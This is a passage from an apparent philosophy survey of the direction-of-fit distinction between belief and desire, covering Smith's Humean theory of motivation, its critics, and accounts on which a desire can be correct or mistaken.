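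McDowell can reply that the depressed woman has lost some of her understanding as well as her motivation. She says the same words as before, but her father's loneliness no longer strikes her as it did. This is believable in some cases, since depressed people often report that things have stopped mattering to them. But it is hard to tell whether her understanding of her father's situation has changed or she is just no longer moved by it. If McDowell treats every loss of motivation as a loss of understanding, no case could count against his view.

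Smith's argument is not conclusive either. The depressed woman has a belief without the motivation, but it does not follow that she had the same belief, plus a desire, when she was well. She may have had a besire then and an ordinary belief now. The Humean explanation is simpler, because her belief stays the same and only her desire disappears, and it fits what she says about herself. These are reasons to prefer it, but they fall well short of showing that besires are impossible. The Humean explanation also applies to Anna, whereas McDowell would have to say that she does not fully see what she owes her neighbour.

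*A State of Besire* (2021) looks for besires outside morality and offers hope as an example. A novelist who has sold twenty copies of a self-published book hopes to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless, whereas a mere desire for the prize would not be. It is also likely to vanish once he learns that somebody else has won. By Smith's definition it therefore looks like a belief, but it is plainly not a belief that he will win. The paper also argues that hope is more than a belief and a desire together. Vera and Alex each have a lottery ticket, want to win, and think they might but probably won't. Alex looks forward to the draw and plans what to buy, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up, so only Alex hopes to win.

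A Humean could answer that Alex and Vera differ in other attitudes, since Vera wants to avoid disappointment and Alex enjoys daydreaming. But the novelist's hope is a problem for Smith's definition whether or not hope can be broken down into other states. Smith treated hopes and wishes as closely related to desire, and said that Humeans could include them in a wider class of "pro-attitudes", but his own test classes at least some hopes with beliefs.

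### Stubborn beliefs and a fickle fan

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the test also misclassifies ordinary beliefs and desires. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he remains sure even when he sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, and her confidence does not weaken when she admits that the existence of evil makes it appear otherwise. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would tend to change his mind. By Smith's definition, none of them seems to have the belief they think they have, but it would be absurd to say that Jim merely wishes that 2 + 2 = 4.

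Sobel and Copp also describe a desire that does not endure. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but she drops teams when they begin to lose, so her desire for the 49ers to win tends to disappear when she sees them doing badly. This does not mean that she merely believes they will win. One might suggest that Sue really wants to support whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp reply that she can satisfy this wish only by wanting some particular team to win, and for now she wants the 49ers to win.

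Law adds the example of preferences that adapt to circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen reported that Indian women rated their health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women had grown content with poor health because they knew that medical care was less available to them. Law infers that their desire for care had disappeared. This is weaker evidence than Sue's case, because a woman may describe her health as good and still want a doctor.

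To deal with awkward desires, Smith suggested that someone who wants something to be so will be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers it as a prize. Sobel and Copp consider whether this could help here. It seems to separate Jim from someone with a desire, since he would not pay for a chance of making 2 + 2 equal 4. It might also show that Sue has a desire while it lasts. But Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, so a lottery that awarded them the win would not give her what she wants. People want many things that they or others have to earn, and many more that they think nobody can hand out, so a person can have a desire without any tendency to enter a lottery for it.

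A defender of Smith might change the prize so that Sue's ticket gives her a chance that the team's injured quarterback will recover in time to play, which would make a real victory more likely. This helps with Sue's case, but not with desires that nobody thinks they can promote. It also changes the definition, because we would then identify her desire by what it disposes her to do while she has it, instead of by whether it survives bad news.

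### What kind of perception?

The examples of Fred and Nicole point to a more general problem about what Smith means by a perception with the content that not p. Sobel and Copp present it as a dilemma. Suppose he means that Clara perceives that the window is open. Then she already believes that it is open, since we would not say that someone perceives that something is so if she does not believe it. The definition would then say that a belief tends to disappear when a person acquires the opposite belief, which is true but uses the idea of belief to explain what a belief is.

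If he means only that the window looks open to her, he avoids the circle, but his account gives the wrong results whenever people distrust appearances. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Law describes a teacher who draws two equal lines on the board, checks them with a metre stick, and adds arrowheads that make one look longer. The teacher rightly goes on believing that the lines are equal.

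Smith said only that beliefs *tend* to disappear, and Law considers whether this rescues him. Sugar is soluble even if a particular lump fails to dissolve because the water is already saturated. Similarly, the teacher's belief might tend to disappear even though something prevents it from doing so. Law replies that we have no reason to think the belief has this tendency. But we do have some reason, because the teacher would probably have believed his eyes if he had not measured the lines. Smith would then have to say what prevents the belief from disappearing. The natural answer is that the teacher believes the appearance is misleading, which brings belief back into the definition.

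Sobel and Copp test two ways to avoid the circularity. The first requires the new state to be a perception that the person takes as evidence against p. But to take something as evidence is to believe that it counts in favour of a conclusion, so this is circular too. The second requires only that the new state have the content that not p. This test works as long as beliefs and desires are the only states involved, because a new belief that not p tends to end the belief that p, while a desire that p can survive both a belief that not p and a conflicting desire. But the test fails once we include other states of mind. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to end an intention to visit Paris, so the test would count the intention as a belief. And someone who becomes content never to have seen Paris tends to stop wanting to see it, so the test would count her desire as a belief too.

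Lloyd Humberstone (1992) read Smith as only describing a difference between two states we already understand, which would arguably make the circle harmless. Sobel and Copp answer that Smith offered his account to answer the question of what a desire is. Their reading seems right, and Smith's reply to Platts depends on it. He needed to say what a desire is, other than a feeling, so that the Humean theory would not be empty.

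### A broader functional definition

Smith's definition is an example of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the part it plays in a person's mental life. Sobel and Copp do not reject functionalism, but they think a plausible version would distinguish beliefs from desires by many differences in their roles, including how they enter into inference. They note that Smith acknowledged this in a footnote.

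A broader definition fits the examples much better. Jim uses the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 to work out how many chairs he needs. Fred leaves his umbrella at home. Sue cheers when the 49ers score and is pleased when they win, even though she will desert them if they lose too often. No single tendency has to be present in every case, so a stubborn belief can still be a belief. The circle is also less worrying, because we don't need to understand "belief" fully before we can understand "desire". A functionalist can define belief, desire, perception and intention together, by how they affect one another and what the person does, just as we can explain the chess pieces together by the rules of the game.

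But Humeans who adopt it lose support for Smith's charge of incoherence, which relied on a single test that no state could both pass and fail. If belief and desire are each a cluster of tendencies, one state might have several tendencies from each. The judgement that a guest needs gentle treatment could respond to evidence and support inferences, as beliefs do, and also move a kind man to act. Smith's definition left room for something like this, because he gave desire two tendencies, to endure and to prompt action, and a desire can have one without the other. Sue's desire might prompt her to go to the stadium every week but disappear when the team starts losing.

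The broader definition therefore gives Humeans a better account of what desires are, but it does not prove that beliefs never motivate without desires. Humeans have to argue instead that a separate belief and desire best explain what people do, using cases like the depressed woman who still thinks she ought to visit her father.

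## Whether direction of fit can be defined as a norm

Smith's definition failed partly because people do not always do what it predicts. Fred, for example, keeps believing that it won't rain while black clouds roll in. An obvious repair is to say that Fred *ought* to give up this belief if it is going to rain, whether or not he does. On this normative account, belief and desire differ in what ought to happen when mind and world disagree. This account easily handles Fred's belief, but it is much harder to say what ought to happen when the world fails to match a desire.

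### The plain version

Platts described, without endorsing, a version in which beliefs ought to change to fit the world and, "crudely", the world ought to change to fit desires. In *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (a 2012 dissertation whose argument about direction of fit also appeared as an article in 2014), Frost explains why Platts needed the word "crudely". If someone wants to commit a murder out of mere curiosity, there is not even a weak moral presumption that the world ought to contain that murder. If "ought" instead refers to reasons for action, the plain version implies that everyone has decisive reason to do whatever they want, which even philosophers who base reasons on desires would want to qualify.

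It is also unclear who or what the "ought" applies to. A man who can no longer get into last year's jeans may complain that they ought to fit him. Frost calls this petulant if he means it as a criticism of the jeans, since jeans cannot notice a requirement and act on it. The same is true of the weather when a woman wants sunshine and gets rain. Only the person with the desire could meet the demand, and we have just seen that people ought not to do everything they want.

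On a more cautious version, which places no requirement on the world, people ought to believe something only if it is so, but can properly want something that is not so. Sobel and Copp use this version to introduce the first of their two objections to normative accounts. When the window is open, Clara's belief that it is shut is false, but Martin's desire for it to be shut is only unsatisfied. Sobel and Copp argue that the cautious version assumes this difference between truth and satisfaction, which direction of fit was supposed to explain.

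A defender can fairly reply that Clara's belief and Martin's desire have the same content, and that the open window fails to match it. We can state this without using the words "true" or "satisfied". The defender can then say that a mismatch counts as falsity when the person ought to give up the state because of it, and as mere dissatisfaction when she need not. The norm would then explain the difference between falsity and dissatisfaction without presupposing it.

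But the cautious version still misclassifies some states of mind. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, points out that people who assume something for the sake of argument, or fantasise about it, don't have to stop when it turns out to be false. These states represent things as being a certain way, as beliefs do, yet the cautious version classes them with desires. Archer concludes that philosophers have confused an attitude's direction of fit with its aim. We have to give up a false belief because belief, unlike fantasy, aims at truth.

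### Zangwill's rational relations

Nick Zangwill proposed in 1998 that the norms connect states of mind with one another. By his definition, as Sobel and Copp quote it, a state with the content that p is a belief only if the perceptual experience that p would make it rational. It is a desire only if it is enough on its own to make it rational for the person to intend that p come about. For example, seeing the closed window makes it rational for Clara to believe that it is closed, and wanting it closed makes it rational for Martin to intend to close it.

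Sobel and Copp's first objection takes a different form here, because Zangwill has to say what he means by a perceptual experience. The driver on the hot road seems to see puddles, but this does not make it rational for her to believe that the road is wet. If we add that she must trust the experience, we have brought in a belief. Smith faced the same circularity, and it is again less worrying for a functionalist who defines these states together.

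The half of Zangwill's definition about desire, which says that a desire makes an intention rational, also has problems. The woman who wants sunshine on Saturday cannot rationally intend to bring it about, since she knows she has no influence over the weather. The definition would also be odd for a follower of Hume. Hume said that no action or volition can conform to reason, so he could not have agreed that a desire makes an intention rational.

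### Humberstone's second-order intentions

Lloyd Humberstone (1992) tried to find the source of the norm in the person's own mind. He thought that what makes a state a belief or a desire is partly a second-order intention, which is an intention about one's own attitudes. Frost reproduces his two formulas, in which B stands for believing, W for wanting, and the stroke for "given that":

- Belief: Intend (not-Bp / not-p)
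- Desire: Intend (p / Wp)

So in believing that the window is shut, Clara intends not to believe this if it is not shut. Martin intends that the window be shut, given that he wants it shut.

Humberstone considered and rejected attitudes weaker than intention. We cannot say that a believer merely *wants* to avoid false beliefs, because she might want to hold a false one. For example, a patient may want to believe that she will recover even if she won't, but her belief would still be mistaken.

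His account suits a Humean in one respect. The standard for a desire comes from the person who has it, so the account does not imply that a murder ought to happen because somebody wants it to. The main objection is that people often have desires they do not endorse. A man who has given up gambling may still want to bet on a horse without intending to. Humberstone saw this and said that "intend" was not quite the right word, but Frost complains that he never supplied a better one. Humberstone also admitted a kind of circularity, because he used intentions to explain what it is to be a state that the world is supposed to match, and an intention is itself such a state. One could add that a hungry dog wants its dinner but presumably has no intentions about its own wants.

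### Gregory's reasons

Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, explains the norms in terms of reasons. On this account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, while desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire, on which a state with the content that P is a desire that P if, when P is not the case, the state gives the person "a subjective reason to make P the case".

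Philosophers usually take a subjective reason to be one that bears on what it makes sense for someone to do from her own point of view, even if that view is wrong. Williams's drinker, who mistakes petrol for gin, has a subjective reason to pour the petrol into his glass. The jeans and the weather have no point of view, so Gregory's definition places no requirement on them. It also fits the gambler's case better than Humberstone's does, because someone can have a subjective reason to bet and a much stronger one not to.

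Sobel and Copp's second objection applies to all the normative versions. On these accounts, being subject to certain norms is what makes a state a belief. Sobel and Copp think instead that a state is subject to those norms because it is a belief. They compare murder, which is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing. Likewise, if beliefs should track the world and desires need not, some non-normative difference between them must explain why.

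Gregory says that his account avoids both of Sobel and Copp's objections. One possible reply to the second is that norms sometimes make a thing what it is. A chess piece is a bishop because the rules allow it to move only diagonally. The bishops and knights on a given board always differ physically, but the difference can be in carved wood on one board and in coloured pixels on another. Similarly, every belief may differ from every desire in some non-normative way, even if no single difference holds in every case. This reply shows that a normative definition is possible, but not that belief is like a bishop. People can also change the rules of chess, whereas nobody decided that beliefs should fit the facts.

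### The cruel desire

A Humean who accepts a normative definition has to be careful about how strongly to read the "ought". A man may want his neighbour's dog to suffer, but it is false that the dog ought to suffer. If a desire is a state that the world really ought to match, then his state is not a desire, which is absurd.

One could avoid this problem by making the "ought" part of what the desire represents. In wanting the dog to suffer, the man represents its suffering as something that ought to happen. He can then have the desire even though the dog ought not to suffer. But his desire then misrepresents the world, so it is open to the criticism from which Hume wanted to protect it.

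Another way out is to treat the norm as one of coherence. Given that the man wants the dog to suffer, it makes sense from his point of view to hurt it, and something would be amiss if he thought his desire had no bearing on what to do. A Humean can accept this, just as he can accept that Howard, who wants to live but refuses his injections, is incoherent. But this kind of norm concerns only what follows from having a desire. It leaves open whether there is something wrong with having the desire in the first place, so it cannot be used to condemn the man's desire or to defend it from criticism.

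So a serious "ought" makes desires open to criticism only if the desire itself contains the claim that something ought to be so. Gregory's definition requires only that the desire give a subjective reason. But one might wonder how the man's desire could give him even a subjective reason to hurt the dog unless he saw something in favour of hurting it. Someone who presses this point will end up treating the desire as a kind of judgment. A Humean has to answer that wanting is enough to make sense of what the man does, whether or not he sees any good in it.

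*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) recommends that Humeans adopt a normative interpretation because it would defend the metaphor against Sobel and Copp. It acknowledges that Humeans may find this too great a concession, since Kantians can happily accept the result. Kant thought that respect for the moral law produces a desire to obey it. Like any other desire, that desire gives a person reason to change the world. A definition in terms of what desires give us reason to do doesn't specify whether they came from reason or whether reason can reject them.

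The concession does less harm to the Humean theory of motivation, which is only the claim that action requires a desire. Many of the theory's opponents, including Nagel, would agree that anyone who acts has a desire. But the concession defeats any attempt to derive Hume's claim about intrinsic desires from direction of fit. If a Kantian can accept the definition and still call the man's desire contrary to reason, then the definition does not show that no desire can be contrary to reason.

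Miracchi and Carter raise the same problem for intentions in *Refitting the Mirrors*. A professor intends to persuade a graduate student to sleep with him, she refuses repeatedly, and he starts to threaten her career. The world does not match his intention, but the error is obviously not in the world, and he should give up the intention. Miracchi and Carter conclude that some norms concern whether a person achieves an aim and others concern whether he should have it at all. Hume could reply that the professor's aim is vile without being contrary to reason, but he would need a separate argument, since we can learn nothing about the second kind of norm from the fact that an aim can be achieved or not.

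### Whether to give the notion up

Some philosophers think no definition will work because direction of fit is a bad metaphor. Milliken argues in *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) that it misleads us about both belief and desire, which play more complicated roles than a single direction suggests. Lauria and Deonna list the idea that the world should conform to our desires among the dogmas they think deserve another look.

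Sergio Tenenbaum thinks philosophers treat several distinctions as one when they discuss direction of fit. One distinction is between the aims that guide theoretical enquiry, in which we move from how things seem to a settled belief, and practical enquiry, in which we move from what attracts us to a settled decision. Tenenbaum thinks this is the best meaning we can give to direction of fit, but that nobody can explain it without already relying on the difference between belief and desire. He also thinks Anscombe's story of the shopper and the detective illustrates a different distinction. The shopper goes wrong in moving from something general, the word "butter", to a particular tub on the shelf, while the detective goes wrong in moving from a particular tub to a general description of it. These are different mistakes in inference, and the difference between them does not support the Humean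 view of motivation.

Frost's criticism is the most detailed. Frost argues that aiming at truth and aiming at realisation are not the same relation between mind and world running in opposite directions, although the phrase "direction of fit" suggests that they are.

No single kind of norm seems to work for both beliefs and desires. Moral norms fail because the world ought not to fit a murderous desire. Biological norms fail because a false belief might help an animal survive. Frost thinks the best candidate is a bare standard of correctness, like the one a score sets for a performance, but such a standard may be too weak to support any "ought". In Gideon Rosen's example, a pianist plays Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata incorrectly to amuse someone, and it need not be true that she ought to have played it differently.

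The two norms also differ in how widely they apply. Every belief either meets its norm or fails to, depending on whether it is true. But Anscombe described a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase to count as a mistake. If practical attitudes are essentially about the person's own actions, they also differ from beliefs in what they can be about, since people can have beliefs about anything.

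Frost thinks these difficulties come from misreading Anscombe as contrasting two states of mind. Anscombe compared a state, the detective's false belief, with an event, the shopper's botched performance, because each can be a mistake by its own standard. In another of her examples, someone says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. The person need not have a false belief about the buttons, and the mistake is in the pressing. Desires do not set a standard for performances in this way. Someone who wishes to kill but does nothing about it has not made a mistake of this kind.

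This seems right about Anscombe, and it should stop philosophers from citing her to support the claim that the world is at fault when we don't get what we want. The shark tackle argument does less damage to the contrast between belief and desire. The man bought nothing by mistake, but he wanted shark tackle and did not get it. We can say that his desire is unsatisfied without saying that anything in Oxford is at fault.

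Defenders' best answer is to give up the symmetry. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* takes the metaphor to describe two roles that a state of mind can play, and not fundamentally a contrast between belief and desire. A state plays the first role if it should be sensitive to evidence, and the second if it has the power to motivate. Gregory's 2012 definition is already asymmetric, because it says that we have reason to change our beliefs, while our desires give us reason to change something else. Frost would object that two such different roles do not deserve a common name. But a Humean can do without a common name as long as the second role is necessary for action, which it can be even if it is not the reverse of the first.

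The price of this answer is that nothing now prevents one state from playing both roles.

### Satisfied and correct

According to *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, desires have both directions of fit. Someone who wants to read a novel represents it as true that there is a reason to read it, and represents her reading it as something to be made true. As in Little's reply to Smith, the two directions concern different propositions. She may stop wanting to read the novel if she learns that it is dull, but learning only that she has not read it yet gives her no reason to stop wanting to read it.

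Not everyone accepts that a state can be like this. *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* argues that only an attitude's "dominant" direction of fit determines its character and function, so a moral belief that also had a desire's direction of fit would still not work as a desire does. *Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014), which responds to theories about institutions, denies that anything can have both directions. But even if no single representation can have both, a desire might involve two representations, one of what the person wants and one of what counts in its favor.

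At the other extreme, *Pleasure and Desire* holds that desires represent how good or bad the options are for the creature that has them, and so have correctness conditions, as beliefs do. It concludes that philosophers are wrong to say that the world is supposed to fit our desires. This does not follow, because a thirsty man's desire may correctly represent drinking as good for him and still go unsatisfied if he finds no water.

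A desire is satisfied if the person gets what she wants. Its correctness, if desires can be correct at all, depends on something else, such as whether what she wants is good. If a woman wants her sick friend to recover and the friend dies, her desire is unsatisfied, but it is hard to see anything wrong with it. A man who wants a dog to suffer may get what he wants, but that gives us no reason to think his desire was correct.

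A fear can be reasonable or unreasonable whether or not it comes true. For example, a passenger's fear that the plane will crash may be unreasonable even if the plane does crash. Hume would say that such a fear is unreasonable because it rests on a false judgment about the danger. So the example shows that a state that can be satisfied or unsatisfied can also be correct or mistaken, but it doesn't show that an intrinsic desire can be mistaken by itself. To show this, a critic of Hume has to explain what is mistaken about the desire to see the dog suffer when the man who has it believes nothing false.

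## Views on which a desire can be correct or mistaken

Some philosophers reply that the mistake is in the desire itself. They think wanting something involves taking it to be good, or taking oneself to have a reason for it, and people can be wrong about that. Two strange examples have helped make this view attractive.

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. She thought we would not understand him until he told us what he found desirable about the mud, though many answers would do, such as that he enjoys the smell. She also imagined a man who says he wants a pin, thanks the person who gives him one, then puts it down and forgets about it. It is hard to see in what sense he wanted it.

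The American philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. In McCormack's retelling of the case in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (2023), the man sees nothing worthwhile in turning on radios, and doing so serves no other purpose of his. He feels no discomfort when he can't turn one on and no satisfaction when he can.

Anscombe's example suggests that we can't make sense of a desire unless the person sees something desirable in its object. Quinn uses his example against the view that a desire is only a disposition to bring something about. The radio man has that disposition, but from his own point of view it gives him no reason to touch the dial. When we act on a desire, our action usually makes sense to us. McCormack suggests that the radio man's action would make sense to him too if he found the smooth turn of the dial pleasant. Many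 philosophers conclude that to desire something is, in some way, to see it as good. They call this view the guise of the good, after a medieval phrase.

Döring and Eker, whose essay Lauria and Deonna summarise, deny that the radio man shows that desiring something involves thinking it good. If he told us that turning on radios was good, we would be even more puzzled. They think he lacks the wider dispositions that normally accompany a desire, such as a readiness to make plans around it. They also say that people go to the kitchen for a drink without thinking of it as good, and want to tell jokes they know to be bad. Lauria and Deonna answer that an odd action may still be justified from the person's point of view. Someone who really thought it good to turn on radios would arguably be irrational to walk past one without turning it on.

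A Humean can agree with Anscombe and Quinn about both men. The radio man is never pleased or disappointed, and the man with the pin forgets the pin at once, so neither shows the usual signs of desire apart from what he does or says. The examples are good evidence that a desire is more than a disposition to act, but weaker evidence that it must also involve a thought about goodness.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

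The simplest way to allow for mistaken desires is to say that desires are beliefs. In *Desire as Belief*, a summary of his 2021 book of the same name, Gregory (2022) holds that to desire something is to believe that one has a normative reason to bring it about. The desire is correct if the person really has such a reason. So the man who wants his neighbour's dog to suffer may falsely believe that he has a reason to make it suffer. According to the publisher's description of Gregory's book, it is foolish to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, as in Hume's example, because the preference misrepresents how much the world and the finger are worth.

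According to McCormack, Gregory counts a belief about reasons as a desire only if it comes with some disposition to act, which may lie dormant. Anna can therefore believe that her promise is a reason to water the tomatoes and still not want to. A Humean will suspect that this disposition is simply a desire alongside an ordinary belief. Gregory has to say that the belief and the disposition are a single state, as defenders of besires do.

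Gregory's view easily explains the case of the radio man, who does not believe he has a reason to turn on radios. But Gregory's main argument is that desires respond to evidence. Suppose a woman wants a cup of coffee, then remembers it would be her third before noon and realises it would make her feel sick. Her desire disappears, just as her belief that she had a reason to drink the coffee would.

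This example is not enough for Gregory, who needs cases in which evidence about value changes what someone wants for its own sake. If the woman wants coffee for the pleasure of drinking it, her desire depends on a belief about what the coffee will do, and Hume could accept that the desire ends when the belief does. An argument might instead persuade a student that the pain of animals matters, and the student might begin to care about it. But a Humean will say that the argument worked only because the student was already capable of sympathy.

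The main objection to Gregory's view is that desires often survive the evidence against them. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, describes Tom, who loves chocolate and is looking at a cake. The sponge looks dry, and only the thick chocolate coating makes him want a slice. A scientist then alters Tom so that contact with chocolate will cause him pain and instantly cancel any pleasure. When Tom hears about this, he believes the scientist and takes the coating to count against eating the cake. Yet when he looks at the chocolate, he still feels like having some. Shaw argues that Tom still has the desire but no longer believes he has a reason to eat the cake.

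Gregory had considered a similar case, a heroin addict who believes that she has no reason to take the drug. He replied that a state so unresponsive to reasons is a compulsion or drive, not a desire. Shaw calls this special pleading, and it does seem wrong to say that Tom doesn't want the cake. Gregory has a better reply in *Alex Gregory's "Desire as Belief"* (2021), a post about one page of his book. Beliefs can also persist after we reject them. A man may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals and still catch himself acting as if they were not. Perhaps Tom has a belief that he has consciously rejected.

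McCormack accepts that there are stubborn beliefs, but thinks they are exceptional. We expect people to give up a belief soon after they see strong evidence against it, but we don't expect this of desires. If desires were beliefs about reasons, they should respond to evidence about as well as other beliefs about reasons do. Gregory could answer that beliefs about reasons are generally less rational than beliefs about trains or the weather. But he still has to say that Tom holds contradictory beliefs about whether to eat the cake, and Tom doesn't seem at all confused about that. David Lewis also raised a formal objection to equating desires with beliefs about what is good.

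### Things that seem good

Dennis Stampe, in a 1987 article, and Graham Oddie, in a 2005 book, compared desires with perceptual appearances, such as a stick's looking bent when it is half under water. Someone who knows the stick is straight can still see it as bent without holding contradictory beliefs, because its looking bent is not a belief. Similarly, on their view, Tom wants the cake because eating it seems good to him, even though he knows that it isn't. Lauria and Deonna explain Oddie's view with the example of Juliet, whose longing to see Kyoto just is Kyoto's seeming good to her. On this view, a desire is correct if its object is good in the way it seems to be.

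This view handles Tom well, and it also gives desires a part in our knowledge of value. Suppose Ruth's legs ache on a long flight and she wants to stretch them into the aisle. She seems to know, without working it out, that the relief would be a reason to stretch. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, McCormack (2022) considers whether her desire creates this reason, which would easily explain how she knows about it. But then there would be at least some reason to satisfy every basic desire, and we think that some desires should count for nothing. McCormack therefore proposes that a desire is either an awareness of value or an illusion of value. On this proposal, Ruth is aware of the value of relief, and we can say that Tom is having an illusion.

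Gregory objects that desires cannot be appearances, because appearances do not respond to reasoning as desires do. Nobody can make the stick look straight by reasoning, but the woman reasoned her way out of wanting coffee. Beliefs do sometimes affect how things look. If someone tells you there are snakes about, the vines may start to look like snakes. But they may look just as snake-like if you are told there are no snakes, because the mere mention of snakes has put you on edge. Gregory concludes that this influence is not rational, whereas the change in the woman's desire was.

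McCormack (2023) replies that evidence can change desires rationally but indirectly. To want coffee for its taste, a person must have some idea of what it tastes like. Her beliefs, perceptions and imaginings give her a picture of the drink, and she responds to that picture with a capacity to pick out what is valuable in it. If she remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, she pictures coffee mixed with mint, and it no longer seems good. Ordinary perception can work like this too. Giulia walks through a eucalyptus forest and sees the round-leaved saplings as a different species from the long-leaved adult trees. After a friend explains that the leaves change shape as the trees grow, Giulia comes to see the saplings as young versions of the same tree.

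The new information may not change how things seem, because the capacity to pick out value can work independently of belief. McCormack thinks this capacity reacts to pleasure especially easily, which would explain why bodily cravings resist argument more than other desires do. Without this detail, the theory would be too flexible, since it could explain desires that follow the evidence and desires that ignore it equally well. McCormack's account, with the detail included, fits the ordinary pattern of desires better than Gregory's does.

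The comparison with perception is less convincing when we ask how anyone could discover that a desire is an illusion. If a stick looks bent in water, we can take it out or run a finger along it. Tom can rely on the fact that the cake will hurt. But the man who wants the dog to suffer for its own sake has made no mistake about what will happen, and the dog's suffering seems good to him. He can admit that it seems bad to nearly everyone else and still trust his own reaction. Hutcheson faced the same difficulty when he imagined a person whose moral sense approved of malice. McCormack's distinction between awareness and illusion explains what it would mean for the man to be wrong, but to show that he is wrong, we need some other way of knowing that the dog's suffering is not good.

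### What ought to be

Lauria (2017), in *The “Guise of the Ought-to-Be”*, thinks that desires depend on evaluations but are not evaluations themselves. On his view, to desire something is to represent it as something that ought to be, which does not imply that anyone has a duty to bring it about. People who say that cancer ought not to exist, for example, need not have anyone's obligations in mind. Presumably a desire is correct if its object ought to be. The man with the cruel desire would then be mistaken because the dog ought not to suffer.

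The "ought" belongs to the way a desire represents its object. Lauria compares this with memory, which represents an event as past. Someone can remember a storm without adding the thought "this happened in the past", just as someone can want to live in New York without forming the belief that she ought to live there.

One of Lauria's arguments relies on the difference between a satisfied desire and a correct one. Suppose a woman desires her sick friend's recovery, but the friend dies. If her desire were only an evaluation of the recovery as good, it would still be accurate, and it could not fail in any other way. Yet it is unsatisfied. Lauria thinks this is because the desire represents what ought to be, and when the world does not match a norm, the fault is in the world. This neatly explains why people say that the world should fit our desires, but it does not rule out Oddie's view. Oddie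 could say that the recovery seems good to the woman, and that her desire is satisfied if the friend recovers, whether or not the recovery is good.

Lauria also thinks that his view explains why people stop wanting what they have. If Sam says "I want to see Niagara Falls" while he is looking at the Falls, his companion will be baffled. Sam may want to go on seeing the Falls, but he can't simply want to see them when he knows that he is doing so. His evaluation wouldn't disappear in this way, since he can still think it good to see the Falls. Lauria argues that a norm does disappear once it is met, so if Sam ought to answer a question and then answers it, it is no longer true that he ought to.

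The argument works better for things people ought to do than for things that ought to be. If every child had enough to eat, it would still be true that children ought to have enough to eat. Lauria accepts that some norms still hold once they are met, and says that the matching desires persist too. For example, a person may desire to treat others with respect while believing that she already does. But the example of Sam then gives his theory less support. We would need to know why a desire to see a waterfall is like the duty to answer a question and not like the norm about hungry children.

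His best argument against Oddie and Gregory concerns explanation. A man wants a paper plane, and his friends understand why when he says that he finds paper planes beautiful. This evaluation could not explain his desire if the two were the same thing. The argument is strong against anyone who says that to want the plane is just to find it beautiful. But Gregory and Oddie can answer that one evaluation can explain another. The man's finding paper planes beautiful can explain why he believes he has a reason to get one, or why getting one seems good to him.

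Lauria's view also overstates what small desires involve. It implies that a man who wants a biscuit represents his eating it as how the world ought to be, which is not how he would describe his desire. If Lauria replies that this "ought" is very weak, it becomes hard to distinguish it from the biscuit's merely seeming good.

As for evidence, Lauria can say that a desire changes when the evaluation behind it changes. He has less to say about Tom, who still wants to eat the cake though he no longer thinks it worth eating. He could borrow Oddie's explanation that eating the cake still seems good to Tom, and that this appearance sustains the desire.

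### Getting what one wants and being disappointed

Tooming looks for a standard in how desires actually change. In *Desire's Own Reasons*, he distinguishes the satisfaction of a desire from the satisfaction of the person who has it. A girl who gets the ice cream she wanted has satisfied her desire, but she may feel let down after a few licks. Tooming holds that an intrinsic desire is correct if its satisfaction would also satisfy the person. He does not equate the person's satisfaction with pleasure, since someone may be satisfied by mere relief, and a pleasure can go on until it becomes tiresome.

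Tooming reaches this view by asking what could count as a reason for a desire, given the kind of state a desire is. Such a reason must be able to affect the desire directly, as evidence affects a belief, and the person must be able to see why it makes the desire fitting. He uses these requirements to argue against Hazlett's view that it is correct to desire something if and only if it is good. Many good things have no connection with a particular person's life, and Tooming doubts that ordinary people's desires reliably respond to goodness of this kind.

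Desires respond to disappointment. If the ice cream keeps disappointing the girl, she will probably stop wanting it. If it is better than she expected, her lasting liking for it will grow and she will want it more next time, even if she has had enough for the moment. People can also learn by imagining getting what they want. Tooming cites a 2020 study by Gaesser, Shimura and Cikara in which people who imagined helping someone reported being more willing to help, whether or not the person belonged to their own group. Other studies found that food cravings grow when people picture the food as appealing.

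This is a better account of learning than Gregory's, because Tooming says what kind of evidence changes a desire for something wanted for itself. He also allows for desires that persist through repeated disappointment, and says that in such cases learning has gone wrong. But the account has trouble with people who want things they will never experience. Tooming says that a woman's desire for future generations to flourish is correct if she would be satisfied to see them flourish, were she alive then. This won't work for a man who wants people to remember him after he is dead, since he can't be alive to see that. Tooming tentatively suggests that the satisfaction of people close to him might count instead.

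A more serious difficulty is that satisfaction often seems unrelated to whether a desire was a mistake. Suppose a father wants his estranged daughter to be happy. He learns that she is, and feels only bitterness that she managed it without him. Few people would conclude that he was wrong to want her to be happy. The man who wants the dog to suffer may be deeply satisfied when it does, which makes his desire correct by Tooming's standard. Tooming accepts such results, and says that a person may still have decisive moral reasons not to have a correct desire.

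It is also unclear why disappointment should make a desire incorrect. A muscle weakens without use, but that doesn't make the muscle mistaken. Tooming would answer that when people keep chasing what always disappoints them, we think they would do better to give up the desire. They usually would, but a Humean can explain this by saying that these people falsely expect to enjoy what they are chasing.

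### Uma and the ice cream

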